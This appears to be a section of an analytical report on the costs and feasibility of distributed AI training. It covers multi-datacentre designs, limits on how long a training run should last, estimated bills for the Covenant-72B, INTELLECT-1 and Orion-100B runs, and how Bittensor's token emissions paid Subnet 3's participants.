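For the largest training runs, it is hard to find enough power in one place at any price. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre can provide. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, has said that training the newest models takes more than two data centres, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*.

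Epoch AI worked out how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run across sites. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity, and imagined a data centre near each plant, with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable connecting them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at an MFU of 30%.

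The sites would exchange complete gradients after every step, as the machines in a single cluster do. Epoch assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds. The time for each exchange follows from the size of the gradient and the length of the ring:

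data to send = 72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

sending time at 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

travel time of the signal over 4,800 km ≈ 0.02 seconds

The exchanges take about 0.22 seconds in total, less than 5% of a step. Even if the chips were idle during the exchanges, a run that takes 100 days at one site would take at most five days longer.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
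| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data-centre buildings | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million, or 0.17% of what the buildings and servers cost. The lost time would cost more, about $1 billion for five extra days on 3.7 million chips at the owner's cost of $2.34 per chip-hour given earlier.

The design avoids most of the losses of internet training because its links are so fast. Epoch calculates that over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, the sites could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters. The planned fibre carries 600,000 times as much data, which is enough to average exact gradients at every step, so the replicas never drift apart and the quality ratio is 1. The accepted share is also close to 1, because one company controls all the machines. Only the computing share falls,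 to about 0.95. The chips therefore need to be 5% cheaper than those in a single cluster to break even, compared with 62% in the earlier example.

This result depends on the large batch, which makes each step long enough that the exchange takes up little of it. Epoch extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. If the best batch size were a tenth of what Epoch assumes, a step would take 0.48 seconds and the chips would be idle 31% of the time. Faster links could reduce the idle time, but the signal's travel time alone would still take up 5% of the step. The company would then have to send data while the chips keep computing, or use a method such as DiLoCo.

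Electricity could also cost more, because many of the plants run only when demand peaks, and such plants often burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner's cost would rise by 24 cents per chip-hour, or 10%, which is twice the cost of the slowdown. The data centres would have to use less power when the grid needs the plants, but perhaps not for long. Epoch cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agree to cut back for about 22 hours a year.

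Epoch expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get one. Splitting a run requires permits in many places, and every long-distance link is another thing that can fail. A future training method might also need more communication than the links can carry.

### What large companies have built

Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, although the distances between them are not public, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI reports that Google split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby buildings and exchanged gradients between them. It also reports that Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

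Microsoft has made the largest public commitment to linking data centres. In November 2025, it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows, however, that the first building in Wisconsin did not start operating until April 2026. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. The network also connects older supercomputers and lets the company move different kinds of jobs between sites, so it can help use idle chips as well as support very large runs.

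Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer, says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. That is about 25 times the price of Epoch's network, though Microsoft can use the fibre for much more than one training run. Even $10 billion would add only about 4% to the $240 billion cost of the buildings and servers in Epoch's design.

Google's newest network can connect 134,000 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites in a single training cluster, according to Google Cloud. These figures are the network's capacity, not the size of a finished run. Decoupled DiLoCo is Google's training method for sites without special fibre. Douillard reports that it trained the 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over the same connections. In simulations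 with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

Smaller companies can now rent such a system. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that uses existing fibre to combine two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. A signal takes less than half a millisecond to travel that distance. Equipment makers such as Cisco and Marvell are developing products for the same market, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

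Little is known about what these systems lose in practice. Microsoft and Google have described the capacity of their networks but not how much splitting a large run slowed it down. Core Automation's two-site run reached slightly better quality than its single-site run, which suggests the loss can be small, but this was only one experiment.

### Why earlier power can be worth more than cheaper computation

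According to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months. Electricity companies are also wary of very large contracts, because they would struggle to find another buyer if an AI company went bankrupt. Several smaller sites in different regions are easier to arrange. But Epoch's 23 sites are all above 200 megawatts, so they would avoid the long wait only if they could use the spare capacity of neighbouring power plants.

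Suppose a company can build now on several sites or wait for power at one. Its chips cost $2.34 an hour to own, and similar chips rent for $4.70, the lower of the earlier estimates for a B200. Each hour of use is then worth $2.36 more than it costs, or about $20,700 per chip per year. If splitting the work slows it by 5%, the company loses 12 cents per chip per hour, or about $5,100 over the chip's five-year life, which is about what it gains by getting power three months earlier.

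This depends on the shortage lasting. If rents fell to the owner's cost, starting earlier would bring no extra profit from renting, though a company might still pay for the chance to release a better model before its competitors. In either case, the computation costs slightly more than it would in a single cluster with the same chips and electricity price, but the company gains by doing it sooner.

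An operator that splits a run this way is still large and can still be found. The average site in Epoch's design would cost about $10 billion. Epoch has used satellite images, official filings and company statements to follow the Wisconsin data centre since workers began clearing the land in July 2023. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and laying the fibre would be hard to hide. Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because it needs less fibre and can use smaller sites.

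## The cost of training for longer

A company that splits a run across its own data centres can start training sooner. Small networks, by contrast, have so few chips that a large run takes years. The formula for the cost per useful FLOP leaves out the length of the run. It gives the same result for a thousand chips working for a day and one chip working for a thousand days, although the slow run costs more in other ways.

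### How network size sets the schedule

The length of a run depends on the combined speed of the nodes whose work the project merges, with waiting time included:

training time = useful FLOP needed ÷ (network's FLOP/s × quality ratio)

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the largest active decentralized network and the one that trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a leading data centre, was 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and an MFU of 30%. With a quality ratio of 1, a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, would take about 3.5 years on Templar and about four days at Fairwater.

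The figure for Templar is probably much too high. By the earlier estimate from Covenant-72B's settings, each merged node did about 5.15 × 10^18 FLOP in a round of 1,270 seconds:

16.9 nodes × 5.15 × 10^18 FLOP ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At the speed Epoch gives for the network, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but it took months. Epoch may have used the chips' peak speed. An average of 24.4 active nodes with eight B200s each would have a combined 8-bit peak of 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

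Templar no longer has a comparable speed to measure. On April 10, 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain that Templar runs on, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Participants in the Teutonic-I contest that followed trained separately.

Data centres have since become faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November 2026, and Epoch AI had projected that the site would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July. At 8 bits and an MFU of 30%, that is about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This is an upper limit for a single run, because a site may divide its chips among many jobs and users (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

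| System | FLOP/s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B's network of mostly home cards, 2026 | 7.5 × 10^15 | 420 years |
| Templar, from Covenant-72B's settings | 6.9 × 10^16 | 46 years |
| Templar, Epoch's estimate | 9 × 10^17 | 3.5 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 years |
| Fairwater Atlanta, late 2025, Epoch's estimate | 3 × 10^20 | 4 days |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 2 days |

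Epoch uses two existing networks as guides to how far decentralized training could grow. One is Folding@home, the largest collaborative computing project so far, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. The other is the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Epoch concludes from them that today's largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

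The computation in the largest decentralized runs has increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Meanwhile, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the leading site at the end of a 3.5-year run would be 64 times as fast as the leading site at the start.

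### What a late model costs

A developer who trains later can get the same model for less money. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast training methods improve. In all three, the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys also grows 1.35-fold a year. Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a $1 million training run to about $250,000 within a year.

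This puts a slow run at a disadvantage even if its chips are cheap. Suppose a cluster needs one month to train a model and a distributed network needs five. To finish on the same day, the network has to start four months earlier, with older methods:

extra computation = 3^(head start in years) = 3^(4/12) ≈ 1.44

In the earlier break-even example, a distributed chip-hour could cost at most 38% of a cluster chip-hour. Dividing by 1.44 lowers this limit to 26%. This correction applies only if both developers use the best methods available when they start.

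If both runs start on the same day, they can use the same methods, but the slower one delivers its model later. Suppose the model would earn $1 million a month until a better one replaces it a year after training starts. It would earn $11 million if training takes one month and $7 million if training takes five. The delay costs $4 million, which may be more than the cost of the training run.

A longer run also costs more in salaries. Ten engineers at $200,000 a year each cost $167,000 a month. At the rental price of about $2 per 10^18 FLOP, the chips for a run of 5 × 10^23 useful FLOP cost $1 million, so each extra month of salaries adds about 17% of the chip cost. The same team could supervise a much larger run, so salaries are a smaller share of a large cluster's costs. A developer that owns its chips also cannot earn money from using them for other work until the run ends.

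### How long a run should last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a limit on training time. They consider a developer with a fixed budget who needs a model by a deadline T and has to choose a starting time S. The developer buys chips at the start and uses them until the deadline. If the computation available per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the run gets

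FLOP per dollar = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computation that a dollar's worth of chips does per year at time zero. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. The best starting time is where the derivative is zero:

H₀ × e^(g × S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

T − S = 1 ÷ g

While more than 1/g years remain, the developer gains more from waiting for better chips than it loses in running time. After that, waiting longer reduces the total compute.

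The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 1.35-fold a year gives g = ln 1.35 = 0.30. Better algorithms and bigger budgets multiply the effective computation in the same way, so their rates add up:

longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (g of hardware + g of algorithms + g of spending)

The result depends on which trends the developer has to wait for:

| Case | Hardware, per year | Algorithms, per year | Spending, per year | Longest useful run |
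|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates used in 2022 | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Newer rates, spending left out | 1.35× | 3× | – | 8.6 months |
| Newer rates with spending | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| The same, but adding chips during the run | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 6.3 months |
| No hardware progress, spending left out | 1× | 3× | – | 10.9 months |

Epoch now prefers the version that leaves out spending, because a developer whose budget grows can add new chips during a run instead of waiting to start. Its estimate for this version ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

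In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues analysed more precisely the case where a developer adds chips during training. The developer no longer has to wait for a larger budget, but the training method is fixed at the start, so chips added later run an old method. Their equation gives a run length of 10.2 months at the 2022 rates and 6.3 months at the newer ones. This case fits decentralized networks well, since participants can join at any time.

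The last row matters because a shortage has recently raised chip rents, so a developer who waited got less computation per dollar from the same chip. While the shortage lasts, developers have less reason to wait, and a longer run makes more sense.

Going slightly over the limit costs little. For a run of L years, the share of the maximum effective computation that the same budget buys is

g × L × e^(1 − g × L)

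At Epoch's newer rates, a one-year run would get 94% as much out of its budget as an 8.6-month run finishing on the same date. A two-year run would get 46%, and the 3.5-year run on Templar about 10%.

The limit also determines how much computation a network can put into one model. In 8.6 months, a network as fast as Covenant-72B's could do about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what was used to train that model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,100 merged nodes with eight B200s each, 65 times as many as Covenant-72B had. Training with so many replicas would probably lower the quality ratio, so the run would need even more nodes.

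Large companies are also approaching the limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says runs rarely last more than six months because their hardware and software would become outdated. But the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch expects it to reach the limit around 2027. Companies would then have to use more chips at once to keep increasing computation at the same pace, and could do so by linking more data centres.

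### When the limit does not apply

The rule assumes the developer buys chips for the run. Someone who rents a small part of a large cloud can wait even longer before starting and then use many chips for a short time, because a thousand chips for a day cost about as much as a hundred chips for ten days. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expect renters to prefer shorter runs than the rule suggests. A small decentralized network cannot add chips to shorten a run in this way, since it has only the machines its participants bring.

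Researchers also don't always have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues respond that competition has much the same effect. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and those that train for far too long or too briefly will release weaker models than their rivals. This argument doesn't apply to a developer without rivals, such as a laboratory that trains on private data for its own use. It can accept a longer run if the saving on chips exceeds the additional salaries and the value lost by waiting for the model.

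A hobby network has even less reason to follow the rule. Its members already own their cards, and they can't save today's idle hours for next year. They may also enjoy taking part or want to test a training method, in which case their work is still worthwhile even if someone else trains a better model.

Even a hobby network can finish sooner by delaying the run, though, if it mainly wants a model of a certain quality. Suppose the run would take 3.5 years with today's methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the same run started about 15 months from now would take 11 months on the same machines, and the network would have its model after 2.1 years instead of 3.5. The new methods have to work over slow connections too.

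### Why Covenant-72B took longer than expected

Covenant-72B shows how much a run's actual length can differ from the length calculated from its settings. An average of 16.9 merged nodes processed about 199 million tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,520 rounds. At about 21 minutes per round, including communication, the run should have taken 81 days.

The actual run took between 108 and 150 days. Covenant AI started it on September 12, 2025, according to its *Checkpoint-One*. On December 29, Epoch described it as still under way. By February 9, 2026, The TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had reported that pre-training was finished.

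| Basis | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, with the maximum of 20 merged nodes | 4,660 | 69 |
| Settings, with the average of 16.9 merged nodes | 5,520 | 81 |
| Rounds in the final report | 6,190 | 91 |
| Actual dates | 6,190 | 108–150 |

Low participation accounts for about 12 of the extra days. The rewards may partly explain why participation was low. TAO Daily reported that token prices and the cost of B200s left participants little room to optimize their work.

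Extra rounds account for another ten days. Lidin and colleagues list the final model at round 6,190, about 670 rounds more than the settings imply. Some of the extra rounds probably made up for failed uploads, since Covenant AI says it reduced its token estimates to account for them.

Covenant AI has not explained the remaining 17 to 59 days in detail. Its progress report mentions two technical problems that could each have caused pauses or repeated work. The main validator, which also stores the copies of the model that new and returning participants need, sometimes ran out of memory. Participants also fell out of step with the model or sent their updates at the wrong time.

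The rounds may also have been longer than the reported 21 minutes for part of the run. Covenant AI shortened them when it noticed that participants had become faster, so the reported length may describe only the later rounds. Dividing the run's actual duration by its 6,190 rounds gives an average of 25 to 35 minutes per round, including any pauses.

A cluster of 1,024 H100s at an MFU of 40% could have done the computation for Covenant-72B in two weeks. If Covenant-72B took the full 150 days to train, a team with such a cluster could have started four and a half months later and finished on the same day. With training methods becoming three times more efficient each year, the later start would have let that team reach the same result with about a third less computation.

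The long schedule explains only a small part of how dated Covenant-72B was when it came out. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat old-fashioned by 2026. The run used less computation than Meta had put into LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, so even a two-week run with the same design would have produced a model years behind the frontier. About six months after its pre-training ended, Covenant-72B also lost its lead among decentralized models to Teutonic-I, which has less than an eighth of the parameters and beat it on ten of the eleven benchmarks that dendriteholdings lists.

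## What real distributed runs cost and what tokens paid for

None of the three large runs on pooled servers has a published bill, but the reports on them give enough detail to estimate the rent for their chips. INTELLECT-1's estimated cost per FLOP is fairly close to that of a rented cluster. At the prices Macrocosmos gives, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B cost more than twice as much per FLOP as rented H100s. Covenant-72B's participants received newly created cryptocurrency instead of dollars, and the network probably paid out tokens worth more than the hardware cost, mostly to people who did none of the training.

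### The bills for three runs

Orion-100B is the simplest case. Cruz gives a price of $1.25 an hour for each of its 48 A100s, and the run lasted about two days:

48 chips × 48 hours × $1.25 = $2,880

$2,880 ÷ (6.6 × 10^20 ÷ 10^18) ≈ $4.4 per 10^18 FLOP

The reported MFU and computing share give almost the same result, since at those rates the computation takes 48.6 hours. The $1.25 is at the low end of what such chips cost, and Macrocosmos may have paid more. The bill also omits development, including a test model with 1.5 billion parameters that the company trained before Orion. That model was trained on almost 15 trillion tokens in total, which took about 200 times as much computation as Orion. DeepSeek's $5.6 million also leaves out earlier experiments, so the figures for the final runs are still comparable.

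For Covenant-72B, Cruz puts the rent of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so it cost about $17.60 per node. Each merged node did about 5.15 × 10^18 FLOP per round, so the cost was $3.4 per 10^18 FLOP. But 24.4 nodes were active for every 16.9 that the project merged, and including the rent of the others raises the cost to $4.9. If the owners also kept paying during the pauses that stretched the run to 108 to 150 days, the cost rises to between $6.6 and $9.1.

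The INTELLECT-1 report gives no total of chip-hours, but its settings imply one. Jaghouar and colleagues list a batch of 128 sequences with 8,192 tokens each. That is about 105 million tokens per node in a round of 100 steps:

1 trillion tokens ÷ 105 million ≈ 9,540 rounds of work by one node

9,540 × 38 minutes × 8 chips ≈ 48,300 chip-hours of computing

48,300 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 58,200 chip-hours including communication

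This assumes that the batch size is per node. The step count supports this, because it implies an average of about ten nodes, which is within the run's range of 4 to 14.

At that average, the rounds would have taken 30 days, but Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* says training took 42. Some of the extra time came from pauses. Whenever a new node joined, all the others waited 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. The team also lost time when it went back to a checkpoint once, after losing 4 of 12 nodes at once. If ten nodes were billed for all 42 days, the total was about 82,000 chip-hours.

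In its estimate of OpenAI's computing costs, Epoch AI uses a typical cloud price of $2 per H100-hour, with a range of $1.50 to $3. At $2, the INTELLECT-1 run would have cost between $116,000 and $165,000. Prime Intellect did not pay this sum because sponsors provided the nodes, but the sponsors gave up chip time they could have used or rented out.

The table compares the three runs with the earlier cluster figures. The last column is the chip-hours multiplied by the price, apart from rounding.

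| Run or cluster | Chip | Chip-hours per 10^18 FLOP | Dollars per chip-hour | Dollars per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale owner, MFU of 40% | GB200 | 0.28 | 2.34 | 0.65 |
| Rented cluster, MFU of 40% | H100 | 0.74 | 2.74 | 2.04 |
| Beam's cluster at an owner's cost | GB300 | 0.97 | 2.20 | 2.1 |
| INTELLECT-1, training rounds only | H100 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1.9 |
| INTELLECT-1, all 42 days | H100 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
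| Covenant-72B, merged nodes only | B200 | 0.55 | 6.25 | 3.4 |
| Covenant-72B, all active nodes | B200 | 0.79 | 6.25 | 4.9 |
| Covenant-72B, all 108–150 days | B200 | 1.05–1.46 | 6.25 | 6.6–9.1 |
| Orion-100B | A100 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 4.4 |

The table overstates INTELLECT-1's cost. It trained on sequences four times as long as Covenant-72B's, so the work that the 6× rule omits is larger and adds about 28% to its FLOP. Including that work lowers the cost to between $1.50 and $2.10. An H100 cluster with an MFU of 40% would cost about $1.50 at the same $2 an hour, so training INTELLECT-1 over the internet cost between 2% and 44% more.

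These figures leave out the quality ratio. A ratio of 0.8 would raise each distributed figure by a quarter. Orion compressed its activations 64-fold, so its ratio could be lower. Cruz calls the compression lossless, but in a small experiment by other researchers, much milder compression multiplied the computation needed by about 1.6. With the same increase, Orion would cost about $7 per 10^18 useful FLOP.

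### How chip prices and MFU change the result

The most doubtful price in the table is the $50 an hour for Covenant-72B's servers. It comes from Macrocosmos, which promotes a competing method, and describes the market several months after the run. In August 2025, just before the run started, smaller cloud companies charged about $2.40 an hour for a B200, according to Nanos and colleagues. At that price, Covenant-72B cost $1.9 per 10^18 FLOP, counting all active nodes. At the $3.68 an hour that SemiAnalysis reported for spring 2026, it would have cost $2.9.

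Cheaper chips would have helped a cluster just as much. At any B200 price, Covenant-72B needed 2.4 times as many chip-hours per FLOP as a cluster with an MFU of 40%. Its MFU of 24% accounts for a factor of 1.7, and nodes whose updates weren't merged account for a factor of 1.4. Waiting for internet transfers added only about 6%, roughly what a good cluster loses to failures. A cluster with the same MFU as Covenant-72B would have been less than a third cheaper.

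The next table shows what each run would have cost with a different MFU at the same chip price. It also shows the chip price at which each run, with its actual MFU, would match the two cluster benchmarks. To keep the runs comparable, all MFUs use the 6× rule, which gives INTELLECT-1 an MFU of 35% while it is computing, instead of the 43.3% in its report.

| Run | Cost at MFU of 20% | Cost at actual MFU | Cost at MFU of 40% | Chip price to match rented H100s | Chip price to match a hyperscale owner |
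|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, all 42 days | $4.8 | $2.7 | $2.4 | $1.49 | $0.47 |
| Covenant-72B, all active nodes | $5.9 | $4.9 | $2.9 | $2.58 | $0.82 |
| Orion-100B | $6.8 | $4.4 | $3.4 | $0.58 | $0.18 |

Better software alone would not have brought any of the runs down to the cost of rented H100s. Covenant-72B could have reached that cost with 2025 chip prices, though a buyer could also have rented a B200 cluster at those prices. Orion's A100s would have had to rent for 58 cents an hour, less than half the price Cruz gives. To match a hyperscale owner, they would have had to cost 18 cents an hour, and the electricity alone for an A100 in a data centre costs about 10 cents an hour.

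### Macrocosmos's claim of 30% of the cost

Macrocosmos says that Orion-100B shows models training "within 65% of centralised paradigms, at 30% of the cost". It credits "heterogeneous, non-frontier, available hardware" but does not show how it reached the 30%. All 48 chips were A100s in data centres, so the hardware was not heterogeneous. Cruz describes mixed chips as a later step of the project.

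The 65% covers only the training phases, and implies that the same chips would have reached an MFU of about 47% with fast links. With synchronization included, Orion ran at 0.65 × 0.818 ≈ 53% of the speed of the same chips in a cluster with fast links. By the break-even rule, its chips have to cost less than 53% of what they would in that cluster, even if nothing else reduces the quality of the result. At $1.25 an hour, Orion would save money only if an A100 in the cluster cost more than $2.35 an hour.

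That seems unlikely for a careful buyer in 2026, since the much faster H100 rented for about $2.74 in October. The eight-A800 server in Luo and colleagues' comparison cost $1.02 per chip-hour, less than Orion's scattered A100s. A 48-chip cluster would cost more per chip-hour because it needs a network between its servers, but the network is a small part of a cluster's cost.

The 30% could refer to the hourly price or to the cost of the finished training, and neither reading fits market prices. If it refers to the hourly price, a clustered A100 would have to cost $4.17 an hour, and Orion would then cost 56% as much per FLOP as the cluster. If it refers to the cost of the finished training, the clustered A100 would have to cost more than $7.80 an hour, above even Microsoft Azure's list price for an H100. A buyer who pays list prices at the largest clouds might pay close to $4.17, but could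 avoid those prices without distributed training by renting an ordinary cluster from a smaller provider.

Cruz also compares replicas. A group of 16 A100s that holds one copy of Orion costs $20 an hour, whereas one of Covenant-72B's servers costs $50. This makes it 2.5 times cheaper to run a replica, but a replica is not a fixed amount of computation. Per hour, with synchronization included, the two do the following:

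Orion: 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP for $20, or $4.4 per 10^18

Covenant-72B: 14.6 × 10^18 FLOP for $50, or $3.4 per 10^18

An H100 server costs 2.5 times as much as an A100 server and does 3.2 times as much arithmetic. A100s are cheap per hour because they are slow. Per unit of peak speed, an A100 at $1.25 an hour costs about 45% more than an H100 at $2.74 or a B200 at $6.25.

Orion looks slightly cheaper than Covenant-72B, at $4.4 against $4.9, when Covenant-72B's cost includes the unmerged nodes. However, Macrocosmos chose its own machines, so it didn't need spare participants or checks on strangers. Both would raise the cost if it opened the system to anyone, as it plans to do.

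The low hourly price makes it easier to take part. A participant can join Orion's system with a single chip at $1.25 an hour, whereas Covenant-72B required a whole server. This helps a network attract many members, but it doesn't change the cost of the finished computation.

To support the claim, Macrocosmos would have to train the same model on the same data twice, once on scattered chips and once in the cheapest cluster it could rent, and stop both runs at the same loss. The cost of each run would have to include synchronization, failed nodes, storage and coordinating servers. The test should allow newer chips in the cluster, since a buyer could rent them. Orion's 1.1 billion tokens are far too few for such a test. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of its size needs 2 trillion. Processing them on Orion's 48 chips would take about ten years and cost $5.3 million. The same computation would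 cost about $2.4 million on rented H100s.

Orion's costs could still fall a good deal. Cruz expects longer rounds to raise the computing share to 97.8%, which would increase Orion's speed to 64% of a cluster's and cut its cost to $3.7 per 10^18 FLOP. He also wants to use interruptible chips, which he says can be up to 90% cheaper than reserved ones. A 54% discount would bring the cost of the original run down to that of rented H100s, if interruptions wasted no time.

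### How Bittensor pays for computation

Covenant AI received no bill for the chips that trained Covenant-72B. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards computing work with newly issued cryptocurrency. Its main currency, TAO, had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor hosts up to 128 projects called subnets, each with its own currency, known as alpha. Subnet 3, also called Templar, was Covenant AI's project for training models.

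The blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that each block creates two kinds of money for the subnets. One is new TAO, currently 0.5 per block for all subnets together. It goes into exchange pools, where people can trade a subnet's alpha for TAO. The other is new alpha for the people who take part in each subnet, up to one per block. By default, they share it as follows:

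- 41% goes to the miners, who do the subnet's work. In Subnet 3, they were the owners of the nodes.
- 41% goes to validators, who score the work, and to investors who have placed their money with them ("stakers").
- 18% goes to the subnet's owner.

A miner who has to pay for electricity or rent sells alpha for TAO and then TAO for dollars. The dollars come from whoever buys the tokens. The TAO that the blockchain puts into the pool helps support alpha's price, but no participant owns it. Adding the value of this TAO to the value of the alpha would therefore count some of the subsidy twice.

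Learn Bittensor's *Emissions* notes that participants receive their alpha regardless of how much TAO enters the pool. So the "halving" of December 2025, which cut the creation of new TAO from 7,200 to 3,600 a day, slowed the growth of the pools but left the miners' pay in alpha unchanged.

Existing holders bear the cost through dilution, as new tokens shrink their share of the total. Subnet 3 had about 3.6 million alpha in circulation in December 2025. Paying participants 5,724 new alpha a day would increase that supply by about 4.8% in a month, so someone who held 1% of the alpha and received none of the new tokens would then hold 0.95%. If demand does not grow, the price of each token has to fall. Stakers lose less because they and the validators receive about half of the new alpha. TAO holders face dilution too, since 3,600 new TAO a day add about 12% to the supply in a year.

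Tokens can lower the price users pay for computation without reducing the cost of producing it. Suppose a training job uses $1 million worth of chip time, and the customer pays $200,000 while new tokens cover the rest. The customer gets an 80% discount and token holders pay the other $800,000, but the job still takes the same amount of chips, electricity and repair work.

If the tokens are worth more than the chip time, the excess is a transfer from token holders to participants and uses no extra hardware. Generous rewards can still cause waste by attracting more machines than a run can use, as happened with some of Covenant-72B's unmerged nodes.

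### What Subnet 3 paid out during the run

The blockchain's rules make it possible to estimate what Covenant-72B's participants received. Covenant AI started the run on September 12, 2025, and finished it 108 to 150 days later. Subnet 3 had not reached its first alpha halving, so it created 7,200 alpha a day for participants. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet "burned" half of the miners' share during the run, so nobody received those tokens.

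Prices are less certain. TokenRadar's *τemplar (SN3)* (2025) gives $7.51 for one alpha on December 14, 2025, and TokenRadar (2026) gives $5.19 on February 13, 2026. The monthly changes on the same pages imply about $8.50 in mid-November and $9 in mid-January. The table uses $7.50, close to the average of the four, on the assumption that the price was similar in the first two months of the run.

| Recipient | Alpha per day | Value over the run |
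|---|---|---|
| Miners | 1,476 | $1.2–1.7 million |
| Validators and stakers | 2,952 | $2.4–3.3 million |
| Subnet owner | 1,296 | $1.0–1.5 million |
| **All recipients** | **5,724** | **$4.6–6.4 million** |
| Nobody (burned) | 1,476 | – |

Renting 24.4 active nodes for the whole run costs between $3.2 million and $4.4 million at $50 an hour per server, or between $1.2 million and $1.7 million at August 2025 rents. Payments to miners came to $2.36 for each hour that a chip was active, almost the same as the August 2025 rent of $2.40.

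At $6.25 per chip-hour, the average miner would have lost more than 60% of what the chips cost. Some may have accepted a loss because they expected alpha to rise, but more likely most had cheaper chips. In that case, Covenant-72B's hardware cost much less than the $4.9 per 10^18 FLOP in the first table, perhaps only $2 to $3.

The network paid out alpha worth between $9.7 and $13.4 per 10^18 FLOP, averaged over the run's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Only about a quarter of this went to the miners, who supplied the training chips. Validators also had costs, but scoring the updates took only a few per cent as much computing as the training. Most of the remainder went to the subnet's owner and its investors. The owner's share may have paid for research and engineering, which a company would count separately from the chips.

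These dollar values assume that participants could sell at the market price. On December 14, the day's alpha payout was worth about $43,000 and TokenRadar put total trading at $48,000, so the price would have fallen sharply if everyone had sold at once. Miners who held their tokens could have made much more, because the total value of Subnet 3's tokens rose from $20 million to $100 million after the run, according to TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant*. Those who still held them when Covenant AI left the network in April 2026 and sold its own tokens lost part of that gain.

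The payments also continued when there was nothing to train. TAO Daily reports that after the run, Subnet 3 raised its burn to between 95% and 100% of the miners' share and held a contest for the fastest training code. The winner earned about $5,000 a day. The burn avoided paying miners for idle chips, but the default rules still gave 59% of the new alpha to the owner, validators and stakers. Including these months would raise the subnet's full cost per FLOP further.

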